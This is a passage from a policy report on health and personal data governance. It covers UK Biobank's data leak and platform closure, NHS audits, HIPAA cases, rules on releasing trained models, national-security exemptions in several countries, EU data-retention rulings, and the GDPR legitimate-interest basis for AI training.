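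The closure affected far more people than the sellers. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers to say the platform was suspended, and at first expected it to reopen in early May. Some wrote back about missed thesis deadlines and paid projects that had stopped halfway. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) announced a phased return from September, with no downloads of results at first and manual checks later. That date also passed, and on 22 October Rory Collins, the chief executive, said that an outside security firm had approved the platform but that the government and health data authorities had not yet agreed, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a 16 December briefing on the "staged reopening".

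The copies that institutions have already downloaded are a bigger risk, and closing the platform does not remove them. Before August 2024, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their contracts ended. UK Biobank now plans audits and will restore access only to institutions that have met their deletion duties. This gives it leverage over universities that want more data, but little over those that have moved on to other work.

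Inoue (2026) concludes in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight must continue after a data holder grants access. The Department of Health and Social Care had taken a similar view in *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), issued in July. Under that guidance, major holders of genomic data are expected to use secure data environments and control international access, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026).

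### What NHS audits find

Audits are the main way to check recipients' claims about themselves. NHS England audits organisations that receive patient data, as did NHS Digital before NHS England absorbed it in 2023. *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished*, a 2022 *BMJ* article, examined seven years of these audits. According to Digital Guardian, a security company that summarised the findings, the audits covered 33 organisations, and drug companies, universities and NHS commissioners were among those in breach.

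The percentage of recipients in breach would be hard to interpret because the auditors' main category includes both serious and trivial failures. According to NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits*, a recipient has an "agreement nonconformity" if it breaks an important condition of its agreement or if it stores data at an equally secure address that the agreement does not name. A nonconformity does not necessarily break data protection law or put anyone's privacy at risk.

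The follow-up reviews show that auditors can find problems and know who is responsible without getting them fixed promptly. One audit covered data controlled by the drug company MSD and a Manchester hospital trust, and handled partly by a company called NorthWest EHealth. Three nonconformities were still open after a review that ended in December 2022. NHS England reported that a second review, using evidence from the last six months of 2023, again concluded that the trust and NorthWest EHealth had not suitably addressed the findings.

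NHS England can suspend a recipient's access, order it to destroy the data or report it to the ICO. It weighs these penalties against the harm they could cause patients, which makes sense when a hospital needs the data to plan its wards. That caution is harder to justify for a company whose research could wait a few months. NHS England also carries out few audits. Its *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) lists four new audits and one follow-up for July, while medConfidential says that hundreds of organisations receive NHS hospital data.

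### HIPAA penalties against research institutions

By October 2024 the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, had settled or imposed penalties in 152 cases, for about $145 million in total. These totals don't separate research from ordinary care.

In 2016 the Feinstein Institute for Medical Research in New York agreed to pay the US Department of Health and Human Services $3.9 million over the 2012 theft of a laptop from an employee's car. The laptop held unencrypted data on about 13,000 patients and research participants. The department's Office for Civil Rights found that the institute had weak rules on who could see the data and on taking laptops off site.

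In the other case, MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, lost a laptop and two memory sticks holding data on more than 33,500 people. It argued that HIPAA's confidentiality duties did not apply because the data were for research. An administrative judge rejected that argument and upheld the office's $4.3 million penalty in 2018. A federal appeals court threw the penalty out in 2021, partly because it found that losing a device is not the same as disclosing its contents to someone outside.

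Both cases began with missing equipment, which is easy to notice. Neither institution was penalized for breaking the terms of a consent waiver or using data for an unapproved study. HHS usually can't fine a recipient that HIPAA doesn't cover, so a university department outside the rule mostly has to worry about breaching its contract with the hospital.

### Downloading data or analysing them in place

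A secure data environment would have prevented some of the failures in this and earlier sections, but not all of them.

| What went wrong | Would a secure data environment have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers posted UK Biobank files on GitHub | Yes, because they would have had no files to post |
| Sellers exported UK Biobank data from the platform | Mostly, if someone had checked outgoing files, though a user can still photograph a screen |
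| A thief took the Feinstein laptop | Yes, if the data had stayed on the institute's servers |
| Someone posted the myPersonality login online | Partly, because strangers could have viewed the data but not easily copied all of it |
| Copies of Microsoft's face dataset outlived its withdrawal | Yes, but researchers would have lost a test set they could easily share |
| The NHS gave hospital records to actuaries | No, because the NHS had approved the recipient and the purpose |
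| Researchers trained Foresight on pandemic records | No, because the records stayed inside and the dispute was about purpose |

In-place analysis works well against copying and carelessness, and its logs make it easier to see afterwards what a project did. But it can limit the tools researchers can use. When UK Biobank moved to in-place analysis in 2024, scientists who study medical images objected because the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank gave some projects exemptions. About 200 institutions still hold downloaded data under those exemptions.

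### When the output is a trained model

Controlled access depends on checking results before they leave, and that check works better for tables than for models. A reviewer can count the people represented by each number in a table and reject small groups. UK Biobank tells researchers to round published counts so that nobody can work out very small ones. A reviewer can't make the same count for a model's weights, because each patient's record may have slightly changed millions of them.

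A model file is also large enough to hide data. The small health-record model that Stibbe and colleagues tested has 49.5 million parameters, or about 198 megabytes at four bytes each. That is nearly 400 bytes for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants, enough for about 100 four-character diagnosis codes. An honest researcher's model wouldn't store records so efficiently, but a reviewer looking at the file could not easily tell it from one that did.

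Data holders have different rules on taking out trained models. Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds patients' genomes, has the simplest. Under its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, researchers may train a model inside the company's environment and take out test statistics and suitable outputs, but never the model. A team can still show that its method works by training on some patients' data and testing on others', but hospitals outside the environment can't use the trained model.

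The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, adopted a related rule in 2025. NIH lets researchers use its controlled-access genomic data only for a project that a committee has approved. If they train a generative model on the data, they may not share the model outside the project or keep it after the project ends, though they may renew an expiring project to keep using the model, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data*. In effect, NIH puts the model under the same conditions as the data because the model may contain some of the data. These conditions apply whether or not a particular model has memorised anything.

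NIH has been this cautious before. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could tell from a study's summary statistics whether that person had taken part. NIH withdrew such statistics from public view, then made most of them public again in 2018 after deciding that the benefits outweighed the risk. The rule on models may loosen in the same way. Tests on some health-record models have found little leakage, and a ban stops other scientists from checking or reusing a harmless model. But NIH could never recall a model whose weights were already public, whereas it could release a withheld one later. A ban with exceptions for models that pass demanding tests would probably be better than a total ban or no ban.

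The NIH rule also has a gap, because it covers only generative models. A model that predicts disease risk can't output a genome, but it may still reveal who was in its training data, much as the summary statistics did.

UK Biobank has been more permissive. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* tells researchers to describe a model's parameters when they publish and applies the rules on small numbers to anything the model generates. In June the oversight committee warned of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model to reproduce participants' data, and asked for a faster review.

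### Orders to delete a model

A developer that trains a model on data it should not have used keeps the benefit even after deleting the data. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to destroy the models too, beginning with the Cambridge Analytica order of 2019. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum required the company to delete any models built with its users' face data. Everalbum's photo app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted one in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops. South Korea's regulator issued a similar order to Alipay in 2025.

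None of these orders was against a university or hospital. The FTC has little power over non-profits, and HIPAA violations usually lead to payments and supervised security improvements. A non-profit that trained a model in breach of a data use agreement would mostly face whatever consequences the agreement specified.

Compliance with deletion orders is hard to check. Everalbum had to swear to the FTC that it had deleted the models, which exposes its managers to prosecution if they lied but doesn't let the FTC see every server. The company said it had already released a new model that did not use the photos by then, so the order disrupted its business less than it might have. A company could also train a replacement on the old model's outputs, and an order that named only the original would not cover it.

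Testing the replacement might not settle the matter either. If a model reproduces passages from the forbidden data, the regulator has good evidence, but a model that memorised little could pass every test despite having learned from the same records. Data holders could make detection more likely by planting a few invented patients in each copy they release. A model that later completed an invented patient's history must have learned from that copy, directly or through another model. UK Biobank traced the Xianyu listings in a similar way, using codes that identified particular projects.

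A deletion order is easiest to enforce if the model never left a secure environment. Genomics England could delete such a model itself and search its own servers for copies. When a university trains a model on NIH data using its own computers, NIH has to rely on the university's assurance that the model has been deleted.

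## National-security exemptions

NIH can ask a university whether it has deleted a model, and the university has reason to answer because it wants more data and grants. An intelligence agency has few such outsiders to satisfy, and the public often doesn't know which data it holds. Who decides that a security exemption applies, and whether anyone can overrule them, therefore matters even more than it does for research exemptions.

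### Outside the law, or inside it with duties lifted

The GDPR has both kinds of national-security exemption. Article 2(2)(a) excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and the preamble gives national security as an example. For controllers that the GDPR does cover, Article 23 lets EU or national legislators restrict rights such as access and erasure to protect national security, defence and several other public interests. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the statute must specify details such as the data it covers and the safeguards against abuse. Legislators can't use Article 23 to remove the need for a legal basis.

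Suppose an intelligence service asks an airline for a passenger list. The GDPR does not apply to the service's own analysis of the list, but it still applies to the airline, which needs a legal basis for handing the list over. If the airline wants to hide the transfer from passengers who ask, it will generally need a statute that meets Article 23.

Since Brexit, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* has expressly covered activities that used to fall outside EU law, including security work. The *Data Protection Act 2018* lifts duties where national security requires it. According to the ICO's *National security and defence exemption*, this exemption can cover most of the data protection principles, obligations and individual rights. The intelligence services have separate rules in Part 4 of the Act, with a similar exemption.

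A controller can rely on the British exemption without a certificate, but it can also ask a minister to sign one. A signed certificate is "conclusive evidence" that the exemption is required. It may describe the data in general terms and apply to data that the controller doesn't have yet. The ICO has published a certificate that the Secretary of State (2024) signed for MI5, the domestic security service. Anyone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, but under the *Data Protection Act 2018* the tribunal can quash the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it.

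That test is hard to meet, but Norman Baker, a member of Parliament, met it in 2001. He had asked whether MI5 held a file on him, and MI5 refused to confirm or deny it, relying on a certificate under an earlier Act. The tribunal quashed the certificate because it let MI5 give everyone the same answer without considering whether a truthful reply to a particular person would do harm. Baker could appeal because he had asked and been refused, but most people in a security database never reach that point.

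#### The American rules

HIPAA permits a hospital to give patient records to intelligence officials but doesn't require it to. The hospital must verify the officials' identities, but it may generally accept their word that they are asking for no more than they need. Patients can normally ask a hospital for a list of certain disclosures of their records, but HIPAA leaves national-security disclosures off that list, so patients have no routine way to learn of them. HHS could investigate the hospital but not the intelligence agency.

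The Common Rule excludes security operations by listing them, alongside journalism and public health surveillance, among activities "deemed not to be research" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). A presidential order from 1981 still requires intelligence agencies to follow HHS guidelines when they do research on people, but the exclusion lets each agency decide what counts as an operation.

Suppose a border agency records interviews with travellers and trains software to detect lies. If its scientists want to know whether software can detect lies at all, the project is research and needs review by an ethics board. If the agency calls the project an improvement to its own screening, no board reviews it. The hospital with the new handwashing routine had a similar choice, but the federal office that oversees research can at least see how a hospital classifies its work.

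#### India's section 17

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023* has one of the broadest exemptions. Under section 17(2)(a), the central government can exempt any state body from the Act by naming it. The grounds include state security, friendly relations with foreign countries and public order. The exemption also covers the central government's processing of data it receives from such a body.

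*Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), an analysis by the Indian law firm ELP, describes the result of exempting a state body as "a regulatory vacuum rather than a diminished one". People whose data the body holds get no notice, no purpose limitation and no individual rights, and the new Data Protection Board has no jurisdiction over it. The government doesn't have to show that each use of the data is necessary, because the exemption covers the body as a whole rather than particular tasks.

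The remaining check is a constitutional challenge. India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in 2017, and people can ask the courts to strike down an exemption that violates it. Venkatesh Nayak, a campaigner for freedom of information, has asked the court to strike down section 17(2) and several other provisions, according to Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026). SFLC.in's *Geeta Seshu & Anr v. Union of India & Ors* (2026) summarises a second petition, in which the petitioners argue that the Board is not independent of the government. The Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

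| Provision | Effect | Who decides | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 2(2)(a) | The GDPR doesn't apply | The state, up to a boundary that the EU's highest court draws | National courts and the European Court of Human Rights |
| GDPR Article 23 | Some rights and duties shrink | EU or national legislators | Data protection authorities and courts, including the EU's |
| UK sections 26 and 27 | Most duties can fall away | The controller, or a minister by certificate | A tribunal, if someone affected appeals |
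| HIPAA 164.512(k)(2) | A hospital may hand over records without authorisation | The hospital, when officials ask | HHS, but only as regards the hospital |
| Common Rule 46.102(l)(4) | No ethics board and no consent rules | The agency doing the work | Nobody under the Common Rule |
| India section 17(2)(a) | The Act doesn't apply | The central government | The constitutional courts |

### Orders to private companies

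Intelligence agencies get much of their data from companies, above all telephone and internet providers. These include traffic data, which record who contacted whom and when, and location data, which record where a phone was. In two judgments of 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether governments could exempt such data from EU law by invoking national security. *Privacy International* concerned British orders that required providers to send bulk data to the agencies, and *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required providers to store data about everyone.

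The governments relied on the EU treaties, under which national security is each state's sole responsibility. The court answered that a provider processes its customers' data when it stores or forwards them, and that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications governs this processing even when a government orders it for security reasons. If an agency taps a cable itself, without placing duties on a provider, the directive doesn't apply, and people must rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

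The orders therefore had to be proportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) sets out what proportionality allows.

| Measure | When a state may use it |
|---|---|
| Making providers send everyone's traffic and location data to agencies | Not as a general measure |
| Making providers store everyone's traffic and location data | During a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited and renewable period |
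| Storing the data of selected groups or places | Also to fight serious crime, for a limited period |
| Storing everyone's IP addresses | For no longer than strictly necessary |
| Collecting a person's data in real time | With valid reason to suspect involvement in terrorism, after independent review |

A court or an independent body whose decisions are binding must also review any order to store everyone's data. The reviewer has to verify that the threat exists, whereas the British tribunal asks only whether a minister had reasonable grounds.

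The line between a company's work and an agency's is less clear when the agency buys the company's product. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point to spyware and predictive tools from firms such as Palantir as cases where it is uncertain which side of the line they fall on. AI training raises the same difficulty. A law requiring a chatbot company to train a model on its customers' messages for a security agency would probably fall within EU law. If the agency installed the company's software on its own servers and trained it on intercepted messages, the training would probably fall outside EU law.

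### What states did next

In April 2021 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, allowed the country to keep storing everyone's connection data, accepting that the threat at the time justified it (*Connection data*, 2021). The court refused the government's request to examine whether the EU's judges had exceeded their powers. It also required the government to reassess the threat regularly, and found that the independent commission's advice on access to the data had to become binding, even though the prime minister had never refused to follow that advice.

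The prime minister then issued *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (Journal officiel), which required providers to store certain data for a year because of a serious and current threat. A year later, *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (Journal officiel) repeated the order. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a European Parliament briefing by Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), cites the scholar L. M. Landerer's criticism that French authorities have affirmed such a threat continuously since 1994.

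The French court also let criminal investigators use the stored data. It reasoned that targeted storage couldn't work, since nobody knows in advance who will commit a crime or where, but that investigators could ask providers to freeze data already stored for national security. In April 2022 the EU's highest court ruled, in an Irish murder case, that police may not use data stored for national security to fight serious crime. France's highest criminal court still accepted the freezing method later. As with England's pandemic records, data stored for one purpose became available for another.

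Belgium passed a new data retention law in 2022. In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who gives the EU's highest court non-binding advice, concluded that EU law rules out several parts of it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Belgian providers can sometimes decide which data they need to keep and extend the retention period. But Szpunar also suggested that states could store everyone's traffic and location data for a wider range of purposes if a "genuinely watertight separation" stopped anyone from combining the different categories.

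In July 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, held that the old power behind the British orders had been incompatible with EU law. By then Parliament had replaced that power and the UK had left the EU.

The Council of the EU's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025) reports that most EU governments now want to exclude national security from any future retention law, regardless of which authority asks for the data. A police force could then obtain data under a security law that EU judges might struggle to review. Mildebrath and González Vidal point out that the European Court of Human Rights could still review such a law, and that EU judges might find another way to do so.

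The evidence that general retention works is weaker than either side's confidence suggests. The same briefing describes a 2026 study of 11 EU countries between 2000 and 2019, which found that crime fell, but only a year or more after governments introduced retention. The effect seems to have come from deterrence rather than more arrests. The study covered crime in general, so it provides little evidence about terrorism.

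### Three cases with outcomes

#### The US census in the Second World War

US law made census answers confidential, and in 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt assured the public that answering could not harm anyone. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau quickly produced counts of Japanese Americans. Its staff later supplied figures for individual city blocks, and the army used them to plan the removal and detention of about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens. Because the figures named nobody, supplying them arguably did not breach confidentiality, but officials could still use them to find the neighbourhoods where Japanese Americans lived.

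In March 1942 Congress lifted its promise of census confidentiality through the Second War Powers Act, which let the government share individual census records between departments for the conduct of the war. In August 1943 the Treasury, which then included the Secret Service, asked for the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau supplied 79 names with addresses and other details, apparently within about a week. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published the evidence in 2007.

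The transfer was lawful, and the power that allowed it expired in 1947. The people on the list had answered the census under a law that protected their answers, and another law then removed that protection. Purpose limitation has the same weakness wherever legislators can change the purpose after the data are collected.

#### MI5's stored data

MI5 can hold intercepted communications and bulk data only under warrants, and it must limit copying and delete what it no longer needs. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled on a claim by the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International. It found that from late 2014 until April 2019 there were serious failings in one of MI5's computer environments, which lacked proper rules on keeping, reviewing and deleting data. It said MI5 should have told the Home Office and its supervisors about them much sooner. The tribunal also held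 that home secretaries had unlawfully approved warrants from December 2016, because they hadn't made adequate enquiries about the safeguards.

The tribunal declared that the law had been broken but did not quash the warrants. MI5 was formally subject to more oversight than almost any researcher in the earlier cases. Ministers and, from 2017, senior judges approved its warrants. They all relied on MI5's description of its own systems, much as American ethics boards rely on researchers' promises. The judges' office learned of the failure in 2019 because MI5 reported it.

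#### Europol's large datasets

EU law directly governs Europol, the EU's police agency, which is not an intelligence service. National police forces had sent it large collections of data, including material from seized phones. *The Guardian* put the total at four petabytes or more. Europol could lawfully process data about suspects, their contacts, witnesses and victims, but in collections this large it couldn't tell which of these groups, if any, a person belonged to. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reprimanded Europol in 2020. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to sort new data within six months and gave it a year to deal with the old collections, deleting data about people with no established link to crime.

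Legislators changed the law before the year was up. From June 2022, Europol had 18 months to sort a dataset, extendable to three years, and transitional rules let it keep working on the old data if national authorities asked. The EDPS sued, arguing that legislators had undone its order retroactively. In September 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed the case because the EDPS was not entitled to bring it, without deciding whether the change was lawful.

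The same reform created a research exemption for Europol, which may now use personal data to train and test algorithms. The conditions are fairly strict. Europol must describe each project, assess the risks, keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them when the project ends. But Europol's own director approves the projects. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reports that a new Commission proposal would give the agency unprecedented access to personal data.

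The three cases had different outcomes for the people concerned, but no court in any of them rejected the use of a security exemption because it had been interpreted too broadly. In two of the cases, legislators granted whatever permission was missing.

### Training models on security data

#### Britain's "low or no" privacy datasets

British agencies hold what the law calls bulk personal datasets, collections that are mostly about people of no interest to them, such as travel records. Since 2016 they have needed a warrant to keep one, approved by a minister and a senior judge. The agencies complained that the requirement covered even public material that any company or student could download.

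David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, reviewed the complaint for the government in 2023. Model training was an important part of the agencies' case. Almost any collection of text large enough to train a language model contains names. Getting a warrant for each collection was slow and made it harder to work with outside experts who faced no such rule. Anderson recommended a lighter procedure.

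The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created one for datasets in which people have a "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. The agency considers several factors:

- the nature of the data
- how far the people concerned published the data or agreed to publication
- if someone else published them, whether an editor or professional standards governed the publication
- how widely known the data are
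- how far others have already used them in public

A judge normally approves a dataset in advance, but can also approve a whole category for a year. Once a category is approved, an agency can add datasets to it without involving the minister or having the judge review each one.

The agencies had a fair complaint, since it makes little sense to require a minister's signature for an archive of newspaper articles. But the Act doesn't limit these datasets to training. An agency can also search them for a particular person, which affects that person far more than having their name among billions of words in a training set. Combining sources also changes the expectation of privacy. A woman may have told the readers of one forum about her illness and the readers of another where she works, without expecting anyone to put the two together.

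Parliament could have written a narrower rule for training that banned searching the collection for individuals. Analysts also need public information about suspects, but the power to search for it is separate and deserved its own justification.

The agencies' use of the new regime is mostly secret. Privacy International's November 2026 report, *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, concludes that British agencies are probably using AI to summarise, translate and profile, and finds serious gaps in the law. Privacy International is a campaign group with an interest in that conclusion, and it says "probably" because outsiders have little evidence. Its shorter account, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, adds that new laws on AI continue to exempt the agencies from many rules.

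#### An Israeli model built on intercepted communications

In March 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, had been building a language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. Their evidence included interviews with people who knew about the project and a public talk by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist. He described an attempt to collect all the Arabic text Israel had ever had, and the outlets reported a figure of about 100 billion words.

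The builders had a technical reason to use intercepts. Commercial models were trained mainly on written, standard Arabic, and the unit needed one that worked on the spoken dialects of the people it monitored. According to the report, the model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists couldn't establish whether the unit had started using it. The military declined to discuss the tool in detail.

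Israel's privacy statute shields its security bodies from liability for infringements they reasonably commit in the course of their work. Even under a stricter law, the model would plainly meet two of the tests that research ethics sets for waiving consent, because asking people would be impracticable and a model of everyday speech needs the data. The tests of risk and people's rights would be harder to meet, because the unit would use the model on the same people whose conversations trained it. Someone whose sleep records help train a diagnostic tool may later benefit from it, but a Palestinian whose calls to her mother helped train this model has no comparable prospect. The model may also repeat parts of conversations, as the model trained on doctors' notes did, or invent an incriminating summary that an analyst believes.

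Microsoft, a private supplier, applied the most visible outside check on the same unit. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off some of the storage and AI services involved. It could act because its terms of service ban mass surveillance of civilians, but the unit could move to another supplier.

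#### American agencies and commercial models

American agencies may not need to train their own models, because they can buy access to commercial ones and use them on data they already hold. The legal scholar Faiza Patel argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) that this use erodes the rules that protect Americans. Many of those rules govern when an analyst may search for a particular American's communications. A model that summarises a whole collection can reveal the same information without an analyst searching for that person.

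Patel's companion article, *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), warns that the Pentagon could use commercial models against Americans. Agencies can buy from brokers location and browsing data that they might need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Until recently, the volume of this data gave people some protection because no agency had enough analysts to read it all. That protection was never written into law, so removing it required no exemption.

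### AI companies' appeals to national security

AI companies have also used security to argue for access to training data. In March 2025, responding to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers have unrestricted data while American companies lack fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission, so OpenAI's request was about copyright, and granting it would not excuse a company from any privacy law.

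Google addressed personal data more directly in its submission. It asked for privacy laws to exempt publicly available information and for flexible copyright rules, and framed both mainly as a matter of American leadership in AI. Many American state privacy laws already have such exemptions. Such an exemption would have the same flaw as the Common Rule's exemption for public data, which ignores how sensitive the information is.

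The argument from competition with China has some force, because security agencies rely on commercial models and a country whose models fall behind may be less able to defend its networks. But the companies would have to show that limits on personal data, in particular, make models noticeably worse. Most of a web collection's value for a model lies in its general knowledge and language, and a developer could remove a great many private details before training without losing much of either. The argument would also extend the exemption from a company's model for the armed forces to its consumer chatbot, which would earn most of the money.

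Existing security exemptions mostly don't help a company that simply says its work matters to national security. India's exemption covers state bodies that the government names, and HIPAA's covers disclosures to federal officials. The British exemption is looser, because any controller can in principle rely on it when security requires, but a company would have to explain why security requires refusing, for example, a customer's request for her own data.

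### The case for secrecy and speed

The agencies have good reasons to want different rules. A suspect who learns that an agency holds his data may change his phone. Even a refusal reveals that a file exists if the agency refuses only when it has one, so agencies want to give everyone the same answer. Publishing a list of an agency's datasets would show an enemy intelligence service which airlines or messaging apps to avoid.

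Bulk collection is also useful. If an agency knows that an unidentified courier landed in Lisbon on one date and in Vienna a week later, it may be able to identify the courier by comparing the two passenger lists, but only if it holds data on thousands of innocent travellers. In a 2016 review of the agencies' bulk powers, Anderson concluded from secret case files that bulk datasets were of great value and that the alternatives were often slower or less effective. His security clearance let him test the claims against operations, so his conclusion is better evidence than a minister's assurance.

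An agency also can't wait a month for a committee's approval if an attack is expected tomorrow. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this for real-time data collection, which can begin before review in urgent cases as long as the review follows promptly.

These reasons support secret review and late review. They don't support removing review altogether, as the Common Rule's exclusion does, or exempting a whole body in advance, as India does. They are also much weaker for model training than for operations. Training takes weeks or months, and developers usually plan it long before, so a judge has time to look at the data first. A reviewer with clearance could test the finished model for memorised conversations without revealing its contents to the public. An agency could also publish how many datasets it had used for training and how many a judge had refused, since neither number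 would help a suspect avoid surveillance.

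## Exemptions written for AI training

A company that trains a commercial model in Europe can't use a security exemption and would struggle to call the work research. Developers of large commercial models there have mostly relied instead on legitimate interest, which Meta and OpenAI both cite for training. Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's ordinary legal bases, and the developer's other duties still apply. The EU is considering an article that would name AI training as a legitimate interest, while Japan, South Korea and India have written or proposed exemptions that go further.

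### How the legitimate-interest test works

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, which the board adopted in final form on 10 November, set out three conditions. A controller, such as a social network that wants to train a chatbot on its users' public posts, must meet all three.

1. *A legitimate interest.* The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and current. Building a chatbot that answers users' questions would qualify, but keeping the posts in case a future product needs them would not.
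2. *Necessity.* The company must have no less intrusive way to get the result just as effectively. If the model works equally well without phone numbers, the company has to take them out.
3. *Balance.* People's interests and rights must not override the company's. This depends on how the training affects them, whether they could reasonably expect it, and what the company does to limit the harm.

The company must carry out this assessment before it starts training and keep a record of it. The board warns controllers against choosing legitimate interest just because it seems less demanding than the alternatives.

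The board had already applied the test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, but it didn't approve any specific model. It said people's expectations can depend on whether the data were public, what privacy settings applied, how the person was connected to the company and whether they knew their data were online. A developer can improve its position by masking names, leaving time between announcing the training and starting it, and letting people object without giving a reason.

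Scraping other companies' websites is harder to justify, because the people concerned may never have heard of the developer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a consultation draft from July 2026, suggest filtering out certain kinds of data and skipping websites that typically contain them or that clearly oppose scraping. Under the draft, a developer may also not have to inform each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. This is realistic for billions of pages, but it weakens the right to object, because people can't object to scraping they don't know about.

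#### The Cologne ruling

In spring 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, and the court refused on 23 May.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive alternative. When they weighed that interest against users' rights, they counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that the company would remove details such as phone numbers, and that users could object or make their posts private.

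Some posts also contained special category data, which the GDPR bans companies from using unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. The court drew on an EU judgment about search engines and reasoned that, for this kind of untargeted collection, the ban applies only once the person concerned asks the company to remove the data. This leaves people largely responsible for protecting their own data, even though they may not know that someone else has posted about their illness.

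The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it isn't a final judgment on Meta's training. Meta was also better placed than most developers because it could notify its users through its own apps, which a company that copies an old patients' forum can't do.

### The proposed AI article

#### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR, as part of the Digital Omnibus, to recognise that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the developer would still have had to show necessity, pass a balancing test, minimise the data, be transparent and offer an unconditional right to object. The unconditional right would have been new, because under the current Article 21 a person has to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the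 company can refuse if it has compelling reasons.

In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EU's data protection regulators supported the article as long as it included safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. The Council's Presidency dropped the article in April, mainly because regulators already accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI, so the change would add nothing. The Council of the EU explained that singling out one legal basis could also weaken the principle that controllers choose their own basis and answer for the choice, and that an unconditional right to object might be technically hard to honour. That last concern is reasonable, because it is hard to remove a person's data from a trained model.

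Agence Europe's headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* was premature. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained that the draft offered little real simplification for AI, partly because it no longer included Article 88c. More than 30 industry associations signed an appeal over the package. According to DIGITALEUROPE, Germany and seven other countries asked for more time at the end of June, and the Council took the planned agreement off its agenda.

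Industry kept pressing Ireland, which took over the Presidency in July. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) urged governments to ensure that the final text supported European competitiveness. That month, a leaked Irish draft restored the AI article as Article 88bis. Governments' ambassadors failed to agree on the package on 7 October but adopted it as their negotiating mandate (ST 14756/26) on 21 October.

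| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, April 2026 | Council mandate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c names it | No separate article | Article 88bis names it |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The ordinary right | The ordinary right, whatever the legal basis |
| Other safeguards | Data minimisation and transparency, spelled out for AI | The GDPR's general duties | A reference to the GDPR's general duties |
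| Sensitive data | Allowed where the developer can't feasibly remove them | Allowed only if "incidental and residual" | Allowed only if incidental and residual, with a duty to delete what the developer finds |

#### Would AI training become lawful automatically?

noyb claims that under the mandate, using personal data in the context of AI "should automatically be lawful". Others think much less has changed. According to Cornelißen, Article 88bis lets a controller use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The balancing test is part of Article 6(1)(f), so a company that relies on it still has to pass that test. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* likewise reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis. The Council itself described the changes as "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal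 data", as White reports.

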